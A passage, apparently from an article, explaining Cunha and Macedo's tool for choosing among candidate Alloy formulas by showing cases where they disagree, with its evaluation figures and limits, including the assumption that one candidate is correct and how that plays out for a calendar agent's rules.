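Cunha and Macedo tested the program on 28 requirements from Alloy exercises. For each requirement, the candidate formulas were one correct answer and up to 27 common wrong answers from students. With 28 candidates, their faster algorithm produced a median of 14 cases and always finished within a minute. They believe judging 14 cases is much easier than comparing 28 formulas, but they did not test this with users. The program does not yet support Alloy 6's features for change over time, so it cannot compare rules about the order of tool calls.

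The method also assumes that one of the candidates is right. In the lab example, every combination of answers selects a repair, even if none of the four does what the person wants. The cases come only from disagreements between candidates, so if every candidate rule for the calendar agent restricts who may read an event, and none requires the email to describe the event that changed, the program won't present the email that tells Bob about lunch as a case.
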